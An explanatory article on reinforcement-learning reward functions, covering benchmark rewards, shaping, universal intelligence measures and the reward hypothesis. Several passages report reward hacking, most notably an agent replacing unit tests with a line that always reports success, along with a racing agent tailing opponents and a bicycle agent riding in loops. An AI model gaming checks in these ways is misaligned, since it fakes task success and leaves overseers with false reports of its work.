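# Toy reinforcement learning benchmarks and real-world reward functions: does algorithm research generalise across rewards?

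## What is a reward function, and who writes the ones in benchmarks?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that calculates this number. In most published work, a person wrote the reward function by hand and packaged it with the environment. Other researchers use this package, called a benchmark, to compare their learning methods. Its reward function is a benchmark reward.

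### A small example

Cart Pole is a common first exercise. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson described the problem in 1983, and a current version comes with Gymnasium, a software library of test environments. At each step, according to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and picks one of two actions. An episode (one attempt) ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The reward is +1 for every step, including the last.

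A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "push towards the side the pole is leaning". The sample program in Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* tutorial uses a cruder policy. It chooses left or right at random, and the pole soon falls over. The program also adds up the rewards, and their sum over an episode is the return. In Cart Pole, the return cannot exceed 500. Learning means changing the policy to increase the average return over many episodes.

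Researchers often discount rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The effect of discounting depends on the reward function, as Cart Pole shows. Gymnasium offers a second reward function for the same task, which gives 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the attempt fails. Both functions are meant to encourage keeping the pole up. But without discounting, a policy that drops the pole at step 10 and one that drops it at step 400 both get a return of −1 under the second function, while the first gives them 10 and 400.

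Discounting restores the difference between early and late falls. A fall at step T has a return of −γ^(T−1), so with γ = 0.99 the return is about −0.91 for a fall at step 10 and −0.02 for a fall at step 400. Under the first version, the discounted return is (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is an increasing linear function of −γ^(T−1). The two reward functions therefore rank all policies in the same order, leaving aside the 500-step limit. An algorithm may not learn equally fast from both, however, because the second gives a reward of zero until the pole falls.

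The learning algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into a better policy, contains none of this arithmetic. A typical algorithm takes in observations, actions and rewards, and has no code specific to poles or carts. A researcher can therefore change the reward function without changing the algorithm's code, or keep the reward and try another algorithm. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the same division as learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. Because the two are separate, researchers can hope that an algorithm developed on one reward will work on another.

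### From the Atari score to the racing stewards

Some benchmark rewards took researchers almost no effort to define. Atari video games come with a score, and the agent's reward is the points it gains. Leike and colleagues consider this an advantage of games because a score makes progress easy to measure. Game programmers chose what earns points, with human players in mind.

Writing a reward for the board game Go takes slightly more work. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024), a workshop paper from Google DeepMind, gives the reward behind AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion in 2016, as zero on every move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Rule sets for Go disagree about the result in rare cases, so AlphaGo's makers had to choose one. They used the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer can score any game. Apart from that choice, the reward is the game's own definition of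 success.

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. An agent makes roughly 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, so a single number at the end says very little about which decisions mattered. This difficulty has a name, the credit assignment problem. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with it by reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards so that an agent learns faster. Their agent, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Its reward was a weighted sum of more than twenty signals from the game, of which these are some:

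| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | whole team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | whole team |
| Dying | −1 | one hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | one hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | one hero |
| One second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | one hero |

The reward for killing an enemy is negative because a kill also brings gold and experience, each with its own reward, and Berner and colleagues wanted to lower the total. The listed reward for a barracks exceeds the reward for victory, but it shrinks as the game goes on. The team multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the minutes played, because the late game otherwise produces so many rewards that the agent neglects the early game. After half an hour, a barracks brings about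 1.3.

The researchers made two more adjustments to turn these signals into the reward that each hero's copy of the policy received. They first subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. They then mixed each hero's own reward, ρ, with its team's average, ρ̄, so that the hero received (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄. At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the team average. The researchers ultimately wanted τ = 1, but found that a lower value gave clearer signals early in training.

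Berner and colleagues wrote this reward once, drawing on their familiarity with the game, and afterwards made only minor changes. They also tried a small run with a reward based only on winning and losing. OpenAI had trained its agent on a discounted sum of future rewards, and for this run the team lengthened the discounting horizon from 180 seconds to an hour so that a distant victory still counted. To their surprise, the agent learned to play fairly well, reaching 155 on TrueSkill, a rating of playing strength on which a scripted opponent reaches 100. But it needed far more experience, and Mathewson quotes the team's remark that it "trained an order of magnitude slower". The agent could therefore learn without the shaped reward, but the run was too small to show whether win and loss alone would have produced a champion.

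By contrast, the developers of Sony's racing agent, GT Sophy, kept changing its reward after seeing how it behaved. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, began with a reward for progress, measured in metres along the centre line of the track, and penalties for leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing grip. Alone on the track, the agent was faster within a day or two than 95% of the human players in their comparison data. But it did not win races against other cars. It learned to follow an opponent that was fast enough, since following earned plenty of reward for progress without the risk of a crash.

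The team therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground. The penalty stopped an agent from earning extra reward by dropping back and overtaking again.

Racing etiquette was harder to reward. In Gran Turismo, as in real motor racing, human stewards judge from context who was to blame for a collision, but the game's collision signal showed only that two cars had touched. Wurman and colleagues tried to write blame into the reward, but stewards and test drivers thought the agent drove more aggressively the more precisely blame was modelled. They finally penalised every collision, whoever caused it, with extra penalties for the worst kinds. On the fastest circuit, a larger general penalty made the agent drive timidly, so they added a separate penalty for unsporting contact there. The final reward was what they call a "hand-tuned linear combination"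 of eight parts, with different weights for different tracks.

A team of four top human drivers beat GT Sophy by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and lost the October rematch by 104 to 52. The revised reward does not account for all of GT Sophy's improvement, because its developers had also enlarged the network, improved the training and changed the practice opponents. Their tests of single components are better evidence of the reward's effect. When they removed parts of the collision penalty, the agent became notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards found it much too unsportsmanlike.

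In Nature's *Peer Review File*, an anonymous referee of the manuscript's first version complains that human expertise went into the input features, the "rather multi-faceted reward function", the practice opponents and the choice of the final policy. The referee adds that the result would have meant more if the same setup had also worked on another task.

### Two problems

Mathewson uses Cart Pole, Go, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo to separate two problems that he thinks researchers often treat as one. The "RL problem" is how to maximise a given reward without wasting data. The "reward problem" is where the reward comes from, who designs it, and how to turn a loose idea of good behaviour into a number. He thinks the field has spent a great deal of effort on the first and not nearly enough on the second. He argues from examples and reports no experiments, so his claim about the balance of effort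 is an informed impression.

He says that rewards come from people in every environment he knows of. That seems right, but it covers very different kinds of work. For Go, people copied down a definition of winning that players already accepted. For Gran Turismo, the intended behaviour (what the people who set the task want done, whether or not the reward captures it) was to race hard and fairly, and only the judgement of stewards and drivers defined "fairly". The team arrived at a definition by showing them the agent, listening to their complaints and rewriting the code.

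The reward hypothesis holds that any goal can take the form of a reward, which might suggest that the origin of a particular reward hardly matters. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the hypothesis one of three dogmas that have shaped modern reinforcement learning. Mathewson responds that it could be true and still be of little practical help. Finding the reward function that matches a goal may be intractable. Even once it is found, an agent may be unable to learn from it, for instance because the rewarding situations are so rare that the agent never reaches one.

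### Rewards that nobody writes by hand

One alternative is to fit the reward function to human judgements. People compare or score examples of what an agent did, and a second model learns to predict their verdicts. Its predictions become the agent's reward. This is called a learned reward, or a reward model. Leike and colleagues argued for this approach on the grounds that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want, and they assumed that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the idea to language models. People rank a model's answers, a reward model learns from the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score well. That algorithm is often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy and was also used to train OpenAI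 Five.

The other alternative is a checkable reward (papers call it a verifiable reward), which comes from an automatic test of the answer. A program compares a solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs code against unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the code does its job. Some benchmark rewards are checkable too, since a computer can check who won a game of Go, but here the task is something a user might ask for. A person still has to write the test, and the test can fail to measure what that person intended. *Reward Function Design*, an online guide, mentions an agent that could get full marks by replacing the unit tests with a line that always reports success. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want.

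### The two disputed questions

Mathewson doubts that anyone can claim an algorithm is universal when all the evidence comes from rewards that the experimenter knew and designed. Those who think such evidence does show generality can point out that the algorithm receives only numbers, whatever their source, and that it makes sense to begin with simple tasks whose rewards everyone understands.

The second dispute is whether work on such rewards delays work on what people want. Mathewson says that it does. Leike and colleagues give a reason to think otherwise: their scheme separates the agent from the reward model, so a more capable agent from ordinary benchmark research can go straight into the system. That reply depends on a favourable answer to the first question, at least for learned rewards. Even then, researchers who work on better agents have less time to work on better reward models.

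## What would it mean for a reinforcement learning algorithm to be universal?

Calling an algorithm universal may mean that, for any reward function, it can be run, it provably learns the best policy, or it performs well in practice. Each claim needs separate evidence, because an algorithm can run on a reward function without learning anything from it, and one that provably learns the best policy eventually may take too long to be practical.

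Many researchers make a weaker claim. The DreamerV3 paper calls its agent a general algorithm, citing its success on many games and simulated control tasks with the same settings.

### Running on any reward

Nearly all reinforcement learning algorithms can run on any reward, since they receive it only as a number and contain no task-specific code. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe the reward as a separate channel "with the simplest possible semantics", so the same agent can attempt chess, a puzzle or a game of guessing coin tosses.

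Some implementations alter the reward before the algorithm uses it. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so an event worth 1,000 points counted no more than one worth 10. DQN could run on any game's score, but it was not always trained to maximise that score.

### What Q-learning guarantees

For some algorithms, mathematicians have proved more than this. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every combination of a state s and an action a. The entry estimates the discounted return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step, the algorithm corrects one entry:

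Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose an entry is 2, the reward is 1, the largest entry for the new state is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the entry moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 2.26.

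Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the whole table converges to the correct values with probability 1, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, possibly with some chance involved. This is the Markov property.
- The rewards have an upper and a lower limit, and γ is below 1.
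- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, infinitely often.
- The learning rates for each entry shrink, but slowly enough. Their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

The proof places no other condition on the reward, including who wrote it or whether it makes sense, so Q-learning is universal within this class of problems. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ran Q-learning under two reward functions in the same small grid world, which contains a goal and a fire. The agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. One function was the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They computed the other so that only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire, would be optimal. Over 50 runs, Q-learning quickly found a cautious policy under the computed reward, while under the usual reward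 it settled on slightly different behaviour.

The guarantee sets no time limit, however, and the table soon becomes too large. Cart Pole has four continuous measurements, and dividing each into 100 intervals produces 100 million states. With two actions per state, the table has 200 million entries. A table could not list every possible screen of a video game.

Researchers therefore replace the table with a neural network that calculates the estimate from the state. Correcting the estimate for one state now changes the estimates for others, including those that the algorithm uses in its next corrections. Errors can then compound, and the proof no longer applies. Leemon Baird published a small example in 1995 in which every reward is zero, so the correct estimates are all zero, yet the algorithm's estimates grow without limit. He used a linear approximator, which is simpler than a neural network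 and could represent the correct answer exactly. Neural networks often learn well despite this problem, but researchers have to test whether they will do so on a new reward.

### A score for performance under every reward

Legg and Hutter wanted a single number for how well an agent performs across all environments. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

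Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent, as a rule for choosing actions from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | one environment, including its reward function |
| E | all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ |
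| K(μ) | the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity |
| Υ(π) | the agent's universal intelligence |

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) sets the weight of each environment. Each extra bit in the environment's shortest program halves the weight, so an environment that needs 110 bits gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that needs 100. Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify this one by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

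By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue scores very poorly, since it can only play chess. A simple program scores higher if it records the reward each action has brought after each observation, and usually repeats the most rewarding one. Legg and Hutter call the measure universal because it covers every computable environment and any kind of agent. They do not claim that an algorithm anyone could build would score highly.

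Legg and Hutter treat the reward as something the environment produces, so a complicated reward function lengthens the environment's program and lowers its weight. Suppose two versions of a racing game have the same cars and tracks. One rewards metres of progress. The other also penalises the driver to blame for a collision, and describing blame takes 1,000 more bits, about as much as two lines of text. The second version then has roughly 2^(−1000) of the first one's weight, and an agent could fail at it completely with no noticeable effect on its score. A learned reward with billions of parameters would have even less weight, unless some far shorter program produced the same rewards.

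The simplest rewards therefore get most of the weight. Legg and Hutter expect an agent with a very high score to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Even if they are right, a high score would not show whether the agent does well on a particular complicated reward, such as one for what people want.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) accept that this makes a practical test difficult to build. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results by complexity.

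### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language. Legg and Hutter measure it on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by at most the length of a translation program. This hardly matters for predicting a sequence of symbols, since a different machine adds only a limited number of errors. But if the translation takes 100 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100. Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents might change, though they expected only minor effects for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

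Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effects can be and called the score "entirely subjective". One of their constructions uses an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward for ever and another brings zero for ever. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, whatever it does afterwards, and any agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001.

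A second construction can favour any policy the experimenter chooses. It puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. With a suitable reference machine, even a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The same construction can be used against AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to choose the best action given the weights of all computable environments. AIXI gets the highest score on the machine that supplied its weights but can score close to the minimum on another.

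Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, and nobody would choose one for a serious test, but nobody has found an accepted definition of a natural machine. Requiring the two machines to translate into each other with short programs does not help much, because it does not determine which machine to start from.

They also review the guarantees that an agent might have across all computable environments. The most attractive is that the gap between the agent's prospects and the best possible prospects shrinks to zero in every environment, but Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent can achieve this. A weaker guarantee, that the gap shrinks to zero on average over time, is possible, but an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where rewards are low and no policy does better. The one known method for achieving it also explores so much that it takes actions it expects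 to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Q-learning avoids these problems because its guarantee assumes that the agent can return to every state and try again.

### No free lunch

Another objection is that no algorithm can be good at everything. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem shows that all methods of searching for the best option, provided they never test an option twice, perform equally well on average when every possible assignment of scores to options is weighted equally. Legg and Hutter report that some critics took this to rule out universal intelligence.

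In a combination lock task, for example, an agent enters a code of 20 binary digits and receives a reward of 1 if the code is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 codes is equally likely to be right. An agent that never repeats a code is equally likely to succeed on any try from the first to the last, so it needs (1,048,576 + 1)/2 tries on average, or about 524,000. No algorithm can do better on average, because a reward of 0 rules out one code and gives no information about the rest. PPO and Q-learning can at best match a program that counts upwards from zero, and they do worse if they repeat codes.

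Now let the reward be 1/20 for each correct digit. The best code is still the same, but an agent can start with any code, change one digit at a time and keep each change that raises the reward. It finds the right code in at most 21 tries.

This method assumes that a higher reward means the agent is closer to the right code. Suppose instead that the right code earns a reward of 1, but every other code earns 0.04 for each wrong digit. The same method will usually finish with all 20 digits wrong and a reward of 0.8, while an algorithm designed for misleading rewards would do well. Across all possible reward functions, each assumption hurts performance as often as it helps.

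Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure because it does not weight all environments equally. Defenders of general algorithms can make a similar, informal argument that real rewards have structure. Small changes in behaviour tend to produce small changes in reward, similar situations call for similar actions, and few people would set an agent a task as hopeless as the lock.

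The reply is good, but accepting it means giving up the claim that an algorithm works on any reward. The remaining claim covers only the kinds of reward that occur in practice, and it depends on how well the algorithm's assumptions fit them. Success on Atari scores is then evidence about rewards with a similar structure. Whether human judgements have that structure is a factual question that neither the theorem nor the reply can answer.

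### Can every wish be a reward?

An algorithm that learned perfectly from every reward function would still be of limited use if some human goals could not be expressed as rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain that if this is true, and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then to build AI "it is sufficient to succeed at solving RL".

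Abel and colleagues tested the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. They considered only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on earlier ones. Markov rewards are the standard kind, and Q-learning's guarantee applies to them.

One of their counterexamples has just two states and two actions. The task is to use each action in exactly one state. Picture two rooms, A and B, that Bob visits in turn, each with a red button and a blue button. Alice is happy with red in A and blue in B, or with blue in A and red in B. She does not want the same colour in both. Write A-red for the reward for pressing red in room A, and so on. Leaving discounting aside, one round of visits pays:

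| Policy | Acceptable to Alice? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Red in A, blue in B | yes | A-red + B-blue |
| Blue in A, red in B | yes | A-blue + B-red |
| Red in both | no | A-red + B-red |
| Blue in both | no | A-blue + B-blue |

The two acceptable policies together earn A-red + A-blue + B-red + B-blue, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So Alice cannot pick rewards that make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting multiplies the rewards in each room by a constant, which does not change the argument.

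Alice can easily solve this problem if she can change what Bob observes. If the state includes the colour of the last button he pressed, she can reward him for pressing the other one. Such remedies increase the number of states, which usually slows learning.

Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no matching reward. Random tasks are a poor sample of what people want, so this result doesn't show how often a real designer would meet the problem. For small environments, their algorithms can quickly construct a matching reward or establish that none exists. But they proved that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

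Bowling and colleagues identified exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if these preferences obey five axioms, the first four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

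| Axiom | What it requires | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Someone cannot rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Majority votes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is better | A limit on the average number of traffic offences |
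| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one | Safety that no gain in speed can outweigh |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows, but cannot reverse it | Using each button in only one room |

Suppose a taxi company wants to carry as many passengers as possible while averaging at most one traffic offence a day. Plan A carries 20 passengers a day with one offence, and plan B carries 30 with two, so the company prefers A. Plan C carries 10 passengers with no offences. If the company tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and C, it averages 15 passengers and half an offence. If it tosses a coin between B and C, it averages 20 passengers and one offence, which is within the limit, so it prefers this option. Mixing each plan with C has reversed the company's preference between A and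 B, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom. Under the first four alone, a reward always exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth guarantees that the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus a discounted value for the rest. In the two rooms, pressing either red or blue first makes the other the better choice next. No discount between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference like this.

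Decades of psychology have shown that people often violate the axioms of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues answer that their theorem is about the goals people express, not how they behave. That answer works less well for systems that infer a goal from people's choices, because their data contain the inconsistencies. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan conclude that a reward can encode only goals whose parts people can compare and measure on a common scale. They want designers to know what is given up by writing a reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out the conditions under which such rewards can express particular kinds of task, including "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

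These results show limits on what an exact reward can express. But a designer may be content with a reward that leads to nearly the right behaviour, and a single number is convenient. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that much of the history of rewards concerns how easily algorithms can compute with them.

### One reward or several?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed the bolder thesis that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Unlike the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can express, this thesis concerns the abilities an agent will develop while pursuing reward. On this view, perception, language and social skills arise because they help an agent earn reward in a complicated world. Silver and his co-authors preferred a single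 reward to methods designed for several objectives, arguing that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. Their thesis does not imply that any existing algorithm learns well from every reward.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse the argument about special cases. They say a single reward is a list of rewards with only one item, so an agent that can handle a list is more general. They accept that one number may be enough for abilities such as imitation, but note that people and animals balance hunger, pain and social ties, and that most practical tasks also have several objectives.

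The usual way to combine objectives is a weighted sum, as in the rewards for OpenAI Five and GT Sophy. Vamplew and colleagues object that some compromises are not optimal under any choice of weights. Suppose that one taxi policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With weights of one half each, the totals are 5, 5 and 4. Any other weights that sum to 1 raise one of the first two totals and leave the third at 4, so the third policy never has the highest total, although many passengers would choose it.

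A company that alternated between the two extreme policies would average 5 on both measures, so the compromise is better only if passengers need every journey to be tolerable. In that case, the designer could still use a single reward by giving the agent the lower of the two scores at the end of each journey. Because that reward depends on the whole journey, the agent would need to keep track of both scores.

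Strict priorities cause a similar problem. If safety always comes before speed, and the reward for speed has no upper limit, no finite penalty for a crash is large enough. If speed can earn at most 1,000 points a journey, a penalty of 1,001 points is enough when a crash is certain. But when the risk of a crash is one in a million, the expected penalty is only about a thousandth of a point, and a slightly faster journey would outweigh it.

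Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make it easier to change priorities later. An agent that sees only the total reward can't tell how much speed and comfort each contributed, so it has to learn again when their weights change. If it receives the two rewards separately, it can learn policies for many different weights at once and switch between them almost immediately. It still needs to have received a reward for everything that people later turn out to care about. Researchers try to relax this requirement by training agents before any reward is known.

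## Does the best algorithm stay the best when the reward function changes?

A benchmark ranks algorithms under its own reward functions. To test whether the ranking depends on those rewards, a researcher would keep the environment fixed, change the reward function and rerun the same algorithms. Many experiments instead change only the size of the rewards, or change the environment along with the reward function.

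### Five kinds of change

A reward function can change in scale, by a constant shift, in density (how often it gives anything other than zero), in delay, or in content, meaning which behaviour it rewards. Several of these changes can leave the best policy as it was:

| Change | Example | When the best policy stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Multiply every reward by 10 | Always, if the multiplier is positive |
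| Shift | Add 1 to the reward for every step | When every policy collects the constant equally often |
| Density | Add rewards for partial progress | In every environment, if the additions follow the shaping formula explained below |
| Delay | Pay all the points at the end of the episode | When there is no discounting |
| Content | Penalise collisions as well as rewarding speed | Only by coincidence |

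Adding a constant to every reward often changes which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal and has a time limit of 100 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0. Without discounting, going straight to the goal earns 10 and waiting earns 0. Now add 1 to the reward at every step. Going straight to the goal earns 5 + 10 = 15, while waiting until time runs out earns 100. An agent that can count steps does better still by waiting for 95 steps and then walking to the goal, for a total of 110.

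Subtracting a constant can be just as bad. If we subtract 3 from the reward at every step, the direct route has a return of 10 − 15 = −5. If a pit one step away ends the episode, jumping into it has a return of −3, so the best policy is to jump in. The constant is harmless when all episodes last 100 steps whatever the agent does, because it then lowers every policy's return by the same amount.

The reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, includes a bonus for every step it stays up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) found that one algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), learned just to stay up for the full 1,000 steps. A constant reward on every step can also slow learning. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes an Atari game in which a large negative reward on every step delayed the agent in learning to estimate future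 reward accurately.

Delay matters mostly through discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 3.7 now, so the agent should prefer an immediate 5. Without discounting, the agent should take the 10 however late it comes. The delay may still slow learning, as it did for OpenAI Five when its only reward was for winning or losing.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

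Reward shaping makes a reward denser, and designers would like a guarantee that it does not also change the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, supplied one. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the five-step example, let the potential be the number of steps covered towards the goal, so it is 0 at the start and 5 at the goal. Without discounting, each step forward adds 1 to the reward, each step back subtracts 1, and standing still adds nothing. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, adds that when a task ends, the potential of the final state must be subtracted from the last reward. An agent that reaches the goal therefore gets 10 + 5 − 5 = 10. One that walks three steps and stops gets 3 − 3 = 0, the same as one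 that never moves. All three returns are the same as under the original reward.

The same cancellation happens for any potential. Over an episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

All the potentials cancel except −Φ(s₀) and the last term. The correction removes the last term, or discounting shrinks it to zero if the task never ends. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

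Now suppose the designer gives 1 point for each step towards the goal and subtracts nothing for a step away from it. The agent can step back and forth for the whole episode and collect 50 points, more than the 15 for going straight to the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for progress towards a destination, and it learned to ride in a loop. The equal penalty for losing ground in GT Sophy's reward prevented the same problem.

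Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environments, though not necessarily in all of them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extended this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies of each task.

These theorems are about which policy is best, but an algorithm still has to find it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a Q-learning agent that receives the extra rewards from potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that does not, provided the second agent's initial Q-values have the potentials added. The potentials act as a first guess about which states are good. The agent needs less exploration if that guess is accurate and more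 if it is misleading. Two algorithms may not be affected equally, so their ranking could change even though the best policy has not.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based reward shaping barely sped up learning on a humanoid robot, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to rescaling than ordinary shaping terms.

### Why scale matters to a neural network

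If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, a Q-learning table that starts at zero ends up with entries ten times as large, and the agent makes the same choices. Neural networks are more sensitive to reward scale, because larger rewards produce larger errors and the size of each correction depends on the size of the error. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) calculated that when the target values double, the corrections to all but the last layer of a network become four times as large. A learning rate that suits one scale can therefore be far too high or too low for another.

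Henderson and colleagues multiplied the rewards that DDPG received by different constants. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, DDPG failed to learn with some multipliers below 0.01. The effect varied between environments and changed when they added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. They varied the scale only for DDPG, so the experiment shows that DDPG is sensitive to reward scale, but not whether its rank among algorithms would change.

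They also compared DDPG with three other algorithms, using each one's default settings: PPO, its predecessor trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), and a related method called ACKTR. The average returns were:

| Environment | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
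| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |

DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three, while TRPO did the reverse. But the environments differ in body and physics as well as reward, and Henderson and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to the physics. DDPG explores by adding noise to its actions, which does little harm to a stable runner but makes a hopping robot fall over. So although these results are good evidence that no single algorithm is best in every environment, they are weak evidence that the reward causes the ranking to change.

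### Clipped and unclipped Atari scores

Atari allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers have trained agents on the same games with and without clipped rewards. DQN needed clipping to play many games with one learning rate. In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping makes a pellet count as much as a ghost, which can be worth 1,600 points, so the agent learns to collect rewards as often as possible. *Return-based Scaling* points out that this is a good strategy for many games, but it works because of how programmers designed Atari games.

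van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to remove clipping without having to tune the learning rate for each game. Their method, PopArt, keeps running estimates of the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the values that the network has to predict. The network learns the normalised value (Y − μ)/σ in place of the raw value Y. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt also adjusts the last layer so that the network's actual predictions stay the same.

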